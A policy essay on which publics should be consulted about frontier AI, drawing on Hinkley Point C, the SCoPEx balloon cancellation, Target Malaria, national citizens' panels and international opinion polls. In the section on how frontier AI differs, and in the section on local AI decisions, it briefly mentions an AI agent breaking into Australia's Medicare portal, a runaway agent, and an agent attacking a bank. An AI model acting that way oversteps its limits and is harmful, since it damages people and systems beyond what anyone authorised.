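The United Kingdom judged that Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel, was unlikely to cause significant harm abroad, and did not formally notify other countries. The site is about 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to Energy Voice. Austria took part anyway, and its environment agency commissioned a review of the safety documents (Becker, in *Hinkley Point C*). The Austrian expert argued that Britain had to assess the consequences of a severe accident, however improbable, unless it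 could show that one was impossible, according to a passage reproduced by the Court of Appeal (2014). The British authorities disagreed. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged their approach, but the courts dismissed the case.

The disagreement was largely about the word "likely". Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would injure a million people, while another is certain to injure one person a year. The expected number of injuries is the same, but a rule that covers only likely effects would require notification just for the second project.

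The committee that monitors the Convention took a stricter view than the British courts. It reported "a profound suspicion of non-compliance", and later asked Britain to suspend work on the £18 billion plant until Britain had found out whether notification would still be useful, according to The Independent. Britain asked Ireland this in December 2016 but repeated that it had no duty to consult, a committee of the Irish parliament later heard (Oireachtas, 2018).

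The Convention's member states met in Minsk in June 2017 to decide on Hinkley and other nuclear cases but endorsed no decision, an outcome that EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) called unprecedented. In a letter to Germany the next month, the UK government (2017) still denied any breach but offered the environmental documents for comment. The member states did not endorse the finding against Britain until February 2019, nearly six years after the project had received planning consent and after construction had begun.

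Britain followed the procedure for its next nuclear plant, Sizewell C in Suffolk. It notified Ireland in July 2020, the Irish government held a nationwide public consultation, and Britain reported its decision in July 2022, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C*. The long argument over Hinkley may have helped change British practice, though the change came too late to affect Hinkley.

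### Public objection: a balloon flight in Sweden, 2021

In early 2021 a Harvard research team was preparing to fly a balloon from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The project, SCoPEx, concerned solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The first flight would only have tested the balloon and its equipment. A later one might have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust, far too little to change the climate.

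The Saami are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia, and some of them herd reindeer around Kiruna. In February the Saami Council, a federation of their organisations, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the project's advisory committee to call off the flight. They complained that the researchers had arranged it without consulting the Saami or the Swedish public, and argued that geoengineering was too dangerous to develop at all. Five weeks later the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the centre, cancelled the flight. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

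The Saami Council worried about the technology the first flight might lead to, much as someone today might oppose a training run because of the systems that could follow it. The flight itself posed little physical danger to anyone in Kiruna. The researchers needed a launch site, and the site's owner had little reason to defend them.

The cancellation also affected people who had no part in the argument. A farmer in Bangladesh might have wanted the research done, as insurance against extreme heat, and nobody asked her. The Saami Council had no mandate from her, and it did not speak for every Saami either, since its members are organisations. (Sweden's Saami also elect a parliament.)

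### Consent: mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Free, prior and informed consent means that a community can accept or refuse a project, not just comment on it. The community decides without pressure, before the project begins, and with enough information to judge it. The idea developed mainly to protect Indigenous peoples, and the UN General Assembly included it in its 2007 declaration on their rights.

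In 2018 governments extended it to gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that raises its own chance of being inherited. A mosquito with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its offspring, but an effective drive is passed to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the insects. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a release in one country could alter the insects in neighbouring countries.

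Some campaigners wanted a moratorium, but the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Egypt, agreed on conditions instead. Their Decision 14/19 calls on governments to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with safeguards in place. It adds that, where appropriate and in line with national law, the consent or "approval and involvement" of potentially affected Indigenous peoples and local communities should be "sought or obtained". Because of the "or", a government could ask a village for consent, be refused, and still say it had sought consent. The decision is also not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the Convention.

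Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. It could not let each resident decide whether modified mosquitoes would fly near their home, so it sought agreement from each village as a whole through meetings with leaders and residents. It also asked for individual consent from people who took part in the research, for instance by letting scientists collect mosquitoes in their homes.

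In 2019 the project released sterile, genetically modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, after the village of Bana agreed and the national biosafety agency issued a permit. Critics in Burkina Faso and abroad questioned whether the villagers had understood the plans. The village could also agree only for itself. That may be enough for sterile males, which soon die out, but it would not be enough for a gene drive that could spread to Mali or Ghana.

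In August 2025 the project released a second mosquito strain, again without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. Less than two weeks later the military government halted all the project's work in the country. The villages could refuse the releases, but their agreement could not keep the project going. Nobody yet knows whether the halt protected Burkina Faso from a danger or deprived it of a defence against malaria, because the trials that might have shown this never took place.

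### Notice, delay and representation

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | Told in advance? | Able to delay or stop it? | Who spoke for them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | Not adequately, for people downwind of Bravo | No | A committee of the Marshallese Congress | 12 weeks to a resolution; redress in dispute 72 years later |
| Australia and New Zealand v. France | Yes | Won an order, which France ignored; atmospheric tests ended in 1974 | Their governments | 6 weeks to the order, 19 months to the judgment |
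| Hinkley Point C | Not formally | No | Governments, an expert and a charity | Nearly 6 years from planning consent to an endorsed finding |
| SCoPEx | Not consulted | Yes | The Saami Council and environmental groups | 5 weeks |
| Target Malaria | Yes, in the trial villages | Villages could refuse; the government stopped the work | Village leaders and residents, then the government | 13 years of work, halted within 2 weeks of the last release |

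Advance notice gave people little power by itself. France declared danger zones around Mururoa for each testing season, so its neighbours knew roughly when and where it would test, but this did not stop the tests. The Saami Council got what it wanted in five weeks, although it was never invited to comment. The Marshallese committee had a broader mandate from the people it represented than the Saami Council did, but achieved much less.

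Who controlled the site and how much would be lost by stopping seem to have mattered more. In Sweden and Burkina Faso, someone outside the research team controlled the site. Cancelling a balloon flight meant losing little, whereas the United States and France regarded their bombs as essential to national security, and Britain had committed itself to an £18 billion power station. Frontier AI resembles the bomb and power station cases, since both the firms and their host governments see a great deal of money and power at stake. However, five well-known disputes can't establish a general rule, and a list like this omits any project that its promoters quietly dropped after a neighbour complained.

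### Where frontier AI differs

Nuclear fallout spread from a known site and a balloon needs a launch site, but a frontier developer can divide its work among several data centres, and the finished model runs wherever customers use it. People who live beside a data centre may object to the noise or the price of electricity, but a runaway agent threatens them no more than people on another continent. If they refuse permission, the firm can build elsewhere. Only a government with authority over the firm, or over a large share of the computing power it needs, could refuse as effectively as the Swedish Space Corporation did.

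It is also much harder to predict whom AI will harm. Scientists can measure fallout and use a weather forecast to estimate who lies downwind. Nobody had a comparable forecast that OpenAI's agent would break into the Australian Medicare portal. The first step of the Espoo procedure, notifying the countries that might be affected, would therefore be hard to carry out. A developer could sincerely believe that its next model was unlikely to harm any particular country, as British officials believed of Hinkley, and conclude that it had nobody to notify. A version for AI would have to cover improbable disasters and notify every country at once, perhaps through the UN.

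States carried out the nuclear tests, so the islanders had a government to petition and Australia had one to sue. OpenAI can't be a defendant at the International Court of Justice, so Australia would have to sue the United States and argue that it had failed to prevent a company on its territory from causing harm abroad. Australia would also need a basis for the Court's jurisdiction, which France refused to accept in 1973.

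Whether the Espoo Convention applies depends less on who owns a project than on whether a government must approve it. It applied to Hinkley, which the French utility EDF was building with a Chinese partner, because the British government had to approve the project. That approval also set a deadline for foreign comments to count. American law requires no licence to train a frontier model, so foreigners have no equivalent opportunity to be heard. If the United States introduced licences, it could add a period for foreign comment without inventing a new procedure.

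Speed would remain a problem. Sizewell C took two years from notification to decision, and developers release new models several times a year. An international consultation on each model would finish after the release or delay it for longer than any developer or host state now seems willing to accept. Consulting people abroad on the general conditions for training and release would be more practical, because the same answers could apply to many models.

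## The case for consulting only the countries that host developers

Asking people about the general conditions for training and release, rather than about each model, leaves open whom to ask. The simplest answer is to ask only the people of the countries that host frontier developers, mainly Americans and Chinese. A government could argue that a consultation is useful only if it can lead to a decision, and that very few governments can make decisions that bind a frontier developer. This argument doesn't require claiming that foreigners matter less.

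### Power over the firms

Suppose a citizens' assembly concludes that no firm should release a frontier model until an outside auditor has tested it. American members could take that recommendation to Congress, which could make it law, and voters could punish Congress for ignoring it. Kenyan members could take it only to a government with no authority over the firm. The recommendation would therefore be much more likely to change something if it came from Americans.

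A host government can influence developers through its purchasing as well as through law, because it is a large customer. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose which "constitutions", the documents of values and rules that developers train their models to follow, the federal government will accept. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would pick three constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal AI testing centre would check the submissions for dangerous gaps. Developers could ignore the result, but they would lose any federal contract that required one of the three.

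No assembly in Nairobi could offer such an incentive. But Frazier also expects large firms and other users to prefer models that meet the federal standard, and there is no reason for that preference to be limited to the United States. If developers sold the same models abroad, 100 Americans would have chosen the values of a system that people in Nairobi also use.

The argument from elections applies to the United States but not to the other main host state, China, which has four-fifths of the two countries' combined population. Consulting Chinese citizens could still be worthwhile. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to deliberate on which building projects to fund, and the local authorities largely followed their choices. However, roads and sewage works are much less sensitive than AI, which Beijing associates with national power, and residents would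 have no way to punish leaders who ignored their views on AI.

Americans can vote their leaders out, but an election covers many subjects at once and comes too rarely to control a particular model. Between elections, officials invite written comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined one such call in each of three countries. The American one, in February 2024, concerned models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It drew 326 comments, about one for every million residents. Australia received 510 on its AI discussion paper, and Colombia received 73 on a plan for adopting AI. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had advertised its call widely or seemed responsive to the few people who answered. People in a host state have a government that could act on their views, but it may not ask for them.

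Even if a government listened carefully to its voters, that would not settle whom to consult, because the ability to enforce a decision is different from the right to make it. In 1954 only the United States could stop its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, but that did not make Americans the only people worth asking about them. A recommendation must eventually go to those who can enforce it, but people from many countries could still help write one and then address it to Congress.

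### Gains at home and risk abroad

Host publics also have a different interest in the answer because they receive more of the wages, taxes and profits that frontier AI produces. By contrast, members of a Belgian citizens' panel wrote in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), a report from Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, that Europe pays for AI in three ways: it buys algorithms from abroad, it loses income when AI takes over workers' tasks, and the profits go to companies elsewhere.

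A made-up example shows how this could distort a decision. Suppose a new model would bring the world $100 billion in benefits, with 60% going to people in the United States and China. It would also impose $150 billion in expected harm, spread evenly over everyone alive.

| Per person | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | $34 | $18 | gain of $16 |
| Everywhere else | $6 | $18 | loss of $12 |

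The model's harm to the world would exceed its benefits by $50 billion, but a host public that considered only its own interests would approve it. Such a public would approve any model whose total harm was less than *b*/*h* times its total benefit, where *b* is the host states' share of the benefits and *h* is their share of the harm. With 60% of the benefits and 21% of the harm, it would accept harm up to about 2.8 times the benefit. It could also wrongly block a model that would find drugs for tropical diseases if the data centres raised its electricity prices.

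People are less selfish than the example assumes, and some residents of a host state benefit much more than others. An American who owns no shares and fears for her job may be more cautious than an official in a country hoping for investment. She also has as much reason as anyone to fear a catastrophe that could kill everyone. The example therefore shows only that a panel of Americans could answer honestly for themselves and still approve something that leaves most of the world worse off. It does not predict how they would vote.

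### A shared public sphere

The political theorists Sarah Song and David Miller have both defended versions of another argument for a bounded public, which is that democratic discussion depends on one. Citizens of one state follow overlapping news, argue in a language most of them share and know they will have to live together after the vote. People who lose on one issue can hope to win on another, which gives them a reason to accept defeat. A stable membership also lets voters learn from their mistakes, because the people who chose a bad policy are largely the ones who suffer from it and can reverse it.

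A worldwide public that existed only for decisions about frontier AI would have little of this. A Bolivian farmer and a Korean engineer might never face another decision together, so neither would have much reason to compromise for the sake of the next one. They would also have no shared newspapers or political parties through which everyone else could follow the argument.

This objection is strong against a world parliament that could pass binding laws, but weaker against asking people for advice. Even within one country, members of a citizens' assembly normally meet for a few days and then disperse, so they don't need decades of shared politics to produce a useful recommendation. Many states also manage with several languages. Belgium's AI panel was bilingual, as Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* notes, and the European Union has brought randomly selected people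 from all its member states together since 2021.

There is still a need for a wider public sphere. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, object that panels of this kind isolate a few citizens from the parties, unions and campaign groups through which everyone else argues. They cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont's view that empowering a few people rarely empowers the many. A national panel can at least try to reach its own country's newspapers and parliament, but being national does not guarantee it a national audience. The Belgian members recorded their surprise at how little interest the Belgian media took in them.

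The stable-membership argument also relies on the people who make a decision living with its results and learning from them. If most of the victims of a bad decision about frontier AI would live abroad, the host country's public would not learn from its mistakes in this way.

### Speed, cost and demands that governments would refuse

A national panel is easier to organise than a global one. The Belgian panel met for three weekends between February and April 2024. A Swiss assembly in November 2025 met for four days over two weekends, in a single language. Neither organiser needed visas for members from a hundred countries or interpreters for dozens of languages. A quicker process could keep up better with new models, and money saved on travel could pay for a larger panel or a second meeting.

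But consulting both main host states would take two panels, one of them in a country where officials could stop it or suppress its findings. If only the American panel went ahead, the process would be quick but would leave out four-fifths of the two states' combined population.

A worldwide public might also ask for something that no host government would accept, such as a ten-year ban on training larger models. People could spend months on the proposal, see the US and Chinese governments reject it within a day, and decide that consultation is a fraud. Organisers can reduce that danger by telling participants at the start who will receive their report and what those people can do. Some danger would remain even if organisers consulted only a national public, because governments often ignore their own citizens' panels. If most of the world wanted a ban and the host states refused, the refusal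 would at least be public, and other governments could use the result in negotiations.

### Coalitions, summits and local decisions

Several proposals would include more countries than those that host developers, but not every country. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests, and for a coalition of democracies to coordinate their rules and share advanced chips. A coalition could move faster than the UN, and its members' voters could remove the leaders who negotiated for them.

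Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, supports the tests but criticises the coalition. He argues that managing the risk requires inspectors to have access wherever the danger is, including in countries the members do not trust, and that people who must follow the rules need to have helped shape them. He also points out that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might distribute, although many have weak health systems and cyber defences. Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards.

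Ryan's first point especially weakens the argument for favouring host states on the grounds that they can bind the firms. A coalition of democracies would leave out China and so could not bind Chinese developers. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both rivals and allies joined. But the treaty is a mixed precedent for equality, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members.

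Restricting summits to capable states would solve the problem of China. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends splitting the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the most advanced systems, and a larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. States could qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation. The paper suggests a core group of the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates.

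Because India and China are on the list, the governments of almost half the world's people would take part. But the list includes no African or Latin American country. Countries in those regions could join the discussion of AI's benefits, but not the core track, where talks on cross-border risks would take place. Leading AI companies would have a place in that track, at least as observers, so OpenAI would be closer to the negotiations than the government of Nigeria.

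Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that inclusion and effectiveness conflict. They argue that a smaller group can reach agreements more easily and that poorer countries already take part in broader institutions. They also want the summits to draw on views from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) and to work regularly with the UN. This division of labour is reasonable for technical negotiations, but it would be fairer if the core group had to answer questions from the countries outside it.

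AI localism, by contrast, moves decisions about AI to cities, regions and other local communities. The term is associated with the governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst. In 2019, for example, San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition. Residents often know better than a national regulator what a system does in their schools or hospitals, and the city council can act on what they tell it.

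Local consultation suits many harms from careless use of AI, but not a decision to train a frontier model. San Francisco's council can control what its police buy, but a village in Kenya has no such control over an AI agent that attacks its bank from another continent. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the American non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recommends matching the public to the decision. Local governments would consult residents about AI in public services, and global institutions would convene the publics relevant to global agreements. On that principle, the case for consulting locally on local uses also supports consulting more widely on risks that cross borders.

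### What Americans were asked in 2023

Foreigners might not need a place on national panels if those panels already thought about them. The closest test of whether a host country's public does so comes from two American exercises in 2023, when models were far less capable than today's.

The Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 people who matched the American population by age, sex, income and region. Over two weeks in June, participants saw pairs of possible endings to a sentence about what they most wanted from efforts to make AI safe. They chose the more important ending in each pair and could add their own. The organisers supplied 92 of the 136 endings and participants wrote the other 44, including the five most popular.

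The winning statement warned against relying too much on systems that people do not understand. The least popular called for an end to regulation. When the organisers grouped the statements by subject, oversight, understanding and governance all ranked above every specific danger. The organisers had removed duplicates, insults and demands they thought nobody could act on. Their example of such a demand was that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Removing these demands kept the list practical, but it also meant that nobody could vote to stop AI development.

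OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It met six of the participants and published a short reply. In the reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation and listed work it was already doing, but did not promise to carry out each of the six recommendations.

The organisers' guiding question was which risks "the US public" wanted to measure and reduce. Participants could have added a statement about people in other countries, but the question did not prompt them to. The recommendations, such as monitoring models after release and publishing data on how people use them, might still protect foreigners by making the models safer for everyone.

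The second exercise had a more concrete result. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic turned the widely supported rules into a constitution and trained an experimental model to follow it, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. It later added one principle informed by the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Members of the public had therefore influenced a product used in many countries, though only Americans had taken part.

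### Panels in Europe

European panels have given their members more time to think, though European countries have less power over the firms. In 2023 the British non-profit Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI, which took a small group of people chosen by lot to public events held alongside the Bletchley Park summit and had them discuss what they heard. Their recommendations included a global governing body for AI in which citizens would take part with governments, companies and researchers. The British government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to reply. The case suggests that a national panel can look beyond its own country, at least when it is held around an international summit.

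Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the theme of the Belgian panel and organised it for the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. It sent out 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024), and drew 60 people by lot. All were Belgian nationals, which excluded even foreigners living in Belgium. Their task was to propose a direction for the EU's AI policy.

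The panel produced nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that schools should teach children to use it critically. In the two messages that concerned the rest of the world, the panel said the EU should promote European values abroad and take the initiative on global agreements. Such an agreement could protect people in Africa or Asia. But when the members explained their wish to "leave no one behind", they asked for a right of access to AI for European citizens. Where the panel discussed foreign developers in detail, it treated them mainly as a threat to Europe's democracy and economy.

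The ministry presented the messages to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). AGE Platform Europe reports that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke at the final event and repeated the phrase about leaving no one behind. By then the panel had little chance of changing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because negotiations had already ended. Press Club Brussels Europe notes that the panel's worries about deepfakes and the environment went further than EU policy. The members wrote that they had done their part and now expected politicians to do theirs.

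Petit and Oleart, who observed the sessions, call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning it made policies already chosen appear to have public support. They argue that the framing and design led members towards the EU's existing plans for investment and partnership with industry. The members did ask for large investments in European AI, which fits that account. But they also called monopolies a danger to democracy and asked whether the whole economic model was still viable, so the organisers did not keep every criticism out of the report.

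The Swiss assembly is the best documented of these cases. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers, at a technical university in Lausanne, sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them in a weighted draw. The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. University graduates were 44% of respondents, 49% of volunteers and 38% of the final group.

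Members chose their own priorities after hearing from experts and two national politicians, and agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, a task force against cybercrime and a label for work made by humans. The international proposals concerned research, copyright and promoting the Swiss label. None of those would reduce the danger that a frontier model poses to people in other countries.

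The questions may have contributed to this narrow focus. The survey asked what Switzerland should prioritise in its AI policy and offered six answers, including privacy, jobs and the prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI. None of the answers mentioned foreigners, although preventing dangerous AI, which received 21% of the choices, would help them too. Asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and only 7% international organisations. That gives some support to the view that politics should stay national, although 27% said they didn't know.

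The centre that ran and partly funded the assembly also supplied the professor who gave the opening lecture, and one proposal asked for lasting research funding for institutions including the centre's own university. Members still rated the organisers' neutrality very highly. The centre described the proposals as a basis for future debate, and its report records no government commitment to adopt them.

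Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day stakeholder assembly in Scotland of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The organisers did not draw a representative sample by lot. Participants considered how Scottish and British ambitions for AI would work in practice. They asked for investment in skills, stricter conditions on companies' access to patient data and a share of the benefits for communities that host data centres. They also recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. The institute's account mentions no reply from the Scottish or British government and no recommendation aimed at protecting people abroad.

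| Exercise | Who took part | What followed | Place of people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US risk ranking, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Meeting with OpenAI and a short reply | Not in the question |
| US chatbot rules, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model and one later principle | Users, but not participants |
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | A small group chosen by lot | No duty on the government to reply | A proposed global body |
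| Belgium, 2024 | 60 Belgian nationals | A presentation to politicians and companies | A call for global agreements |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | A basis for further debate | Research, copyright and the Swiss label |
| Edinburgh | 99 stakeholders | Recommendations to two governments | No reported recommendation |

National panels can evidently produce sensible advice, and nothing here suggests that their members were indifferent to foreigners. They mostly answered the questions their organisers asked, which were about their own country or the EU. The Belgian and Swiss panels also had little reason to discuss what a host country owes to others, since neither country has a leading frontier developer. A panel of Americans might answer very differently if asked directly about the danger to people abroad.

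### Adding people abroad to a national panel

A host state could take harm to people abroad into account without consulting every country. It could instruct a national panel to give a death in Lagos the same weight as one in Los Angeles. To help ensure that the panel follows this instruction, the organisers could call witnesses from exposed countries, have members report separately on the effects at home and abroad, and require the government to respond to both parts. This would keep most of the speed and low cost of a national panel. A law could also require a new panel whenever the government changed its general conditions for training or releasing models.

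The members would still have to imagine life in other countries. An American might understand that a cyberattack could close a hospital in Lagos but not know whether patients could reach another one, or how long the power would stay on. A Nigerian doctor could tell her, if the organisers invited one. The organisers might also invite a witness who suited the government better, and nobody in Nigeria would have any say in that choice.

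Reserving seats for non-residents would let them question the witnesses and argue with the other members. An advisory panel passes no laws, so letting non-residents join would not give them a vote in an American election. They would need interpreters and either visas or a reliable internet connection, which would add to the cost.

Ten seats on an American panel of 100 would be enough to put one non-resident at each of ten discussion tables, but the rest of the world would be very thinly represented. Each of the ten would represent nearly 800 million people outside the United States, compared with about 4 million people for each of the 90 residents. The non-residents could correct mistakes and perhaps change minds, but they would lose any vote that divided Americans from everyone else. Publishing their votes separately would at least reveal such a division.

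Other countries could put the same questions to their own panels and pool the results, an arrangement known as linked national panels. Members of these panels would not need an invitation from an American organiser. Until such panels exist, a host-state panel with foreign members and a duty to consider harm abroad would be better than the national panels held so far, although the host government would still decide which foreigners to hear and what to ask them.

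## Whether publics in different countries see AI risk differently

Linked national panels would cost more than a single American one, and they would be most useful if their answers differed from the American answer. If people everywhere judged the risk of frontier AI alike, leaving most of them out would still be unfair, but the advice would be much the same. Opinion polls show that feelings about AI in general vary widely between countries, but they show much less about how people judge the danger of a catastrophe or whether they want developers to slow down.

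### What pollsters have asked

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, but 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). American concern has since reached 52%, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew's *Young adults concerned about AI* (June 2026).

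The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers far more countries. In 2021 interviewers asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people "in this country" over the next 20 years, according to the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, also from the foundation, reports that 39% of respondents worldwide said mostly help and 28% said mostly harm. In Eastern Africa 51% expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia, the foundation reports. These interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion now. In the 2025 wave, interviewers asked how much people worried about ten hazards, from food to wildfires, but not about AI.

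The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the American exercises of 2023, now holds online sessions called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions about AI and explain their views. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an eighth round, which asked what economic future people wanted from AI and had about 16 participants per country on average. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A single round can therefore gather arguments from many places, but it can't show whether, for example, Kenyans and Americans disagree.

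The Ipsos AI Monitor and the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) are two other large surveys, both with online samples. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on both and on other sources, finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while people in North America and Europe expect less from it. It also finds that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That is compatible with the concern in the Pew survey, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited about it.

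| Survey | Who answered | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate American samples | Mostly by telephone or face to face |
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | About 125,000 people in 121 countries | By telephone or face to face |
| Global Dialogues, eighth round | 1,041 people in 64 countries | Online |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025 | About 23,000 adults in 30 countries | Online |
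| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | Online |

### Unease about AI and fear of a catastrophe

Pew's question doesn't distinguish between different worries about AI. An American who worries that her son will use a chatbot to cheat at school and one who expects AI to cause human extinction could both say they were more concerned than excited. The World Risk Poll's question leaves out harm that crosses borders, so a respondent who thought AI would enrich his own country and endanger everyone else's should have answered "mostly help".

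A poll by the British research firm Public First came a little closer to measuring views of risk by asking more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. According to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third named the development of AI, more than named immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. But someone who chose AI might have been thinking of jobs, faked videos or a system that nobody could control.

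General feelings about AI are also a weak guide to whether people want developers to slow down. A worried Belgian might want Europe to build its own models faster so that it depends less on American firms. An enthusiastic Indian might want a release delayed for outside testing because he plans to run his business on the model. To learn what people want, a pollster would have to ask them directly whether they favor a delay, and say how long it would last and what they would give up for it.

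The same person can also feel both fear and enthusiasm about AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes how Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. One South African proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee, and also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". A forced choice between hope and worry would have recorded only one of these feelings. Gallup dropped that format and now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling.

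Public trust in regulators bears directly on who should run a consultation. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. A panel convened by Washington or Beijing would therefore start at a disadvantage abroad, however fairly it treated its foreign members. The finding also favours panels run by people's own governments, particularly in Southeast Asia, where Stanford HAI reports the most trust in national governments to regulate AI.

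### One question, three publics

The choice of public can change a poll's result even when nobody changes their mind. Pew's question about concern shows how large the change can be when results from the two countries with the highest figures and the two with the lowest are combined in a weighted average.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 0.35 |
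| Italy | 50% | 0.06 |
| India | 19% | 1.45 |
| South Korea | 16% | 0.05 |

If each of the four countries in the table has equal weight, 34% of people are more concerned than excited about AI. If each person has equal weight, the figure falls to 26%, because three-quarters of the people in these countries are Indian. If only host states count, it rises to 50%, the figure for the United States, which is the only host state in the table. The choice of weighting therefore changes the result by up to 24 points, far more than the roughly 3 points of sampling error in a typical national poll. The change is larger than it would be with all 25 countries because these four come from the ends of the range, though the equal-weight figure happens to match Pew's median.

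The host-state figure has a serious gap because Pew did not survey China. China has four-fifths of the host states' combined population, so if *c* is the percentage of Chinese people who are more concerned than excited, the combined figure is 0.8*c* + 10. If the Chinese were as concerned as Americans, it would be 50%. If they were as concerned as South Koreans, it would be 23%, which is lower than the population-weighted figure for all four countries. We therefore can't tell from this survey whether consulting only the host states would favor a public that is more worried than the rest of the world or less.

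The older World Risk Poll suggests that the combined public of the two host states, China and the United States, is more optimistic about AI than the world as a whole. In Eastern Asia, where most people are Chinese, 57% expected AI mostly to help their country. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports 25% for more religious Americans and 43% for those who said religion was not an important part of their daily lives, so the national figure probably lay somewhere between. If China matched its region, between 51% and 54% of the two host populations expected AI mostly to help, compared with 39% of the world. This is only a rough estimate, because it uses a regional average for China and the answers are now five years old. It suggests that a combined figure for the host states would mostly reflect Chinese opinion and hide a large disagreement with the United States.

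Members of an assembly may change their minds, but their initial views would probably differ by country. In a group of 100 that matched the American figure, about 50 people would arrive more concerned than excited, compared with 19 in a group that matched the Indian figure.

### Explaining the gaps

The evidence conflicts on whether national income explains these differences. In a 2021 poll, people in poorer countries were among the most wary of AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, Indians were much less concerned than Americans, but South Koreans, who are far richer than Indians, were the least concerned of all. The two polls used different questions and AI changed a great deal between them, so they cannot show that opinion in poor countries has reversed.

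The foundation suggested that Eastern Asians might be optimistic because several of their countries lead in developing AI, and that some people elsewhere might see AI as reinforcing existing inequalities. This explanation fits South Korea and Eastern Africa but not the United States, which has most of the leading developers and one of the most worried publics.

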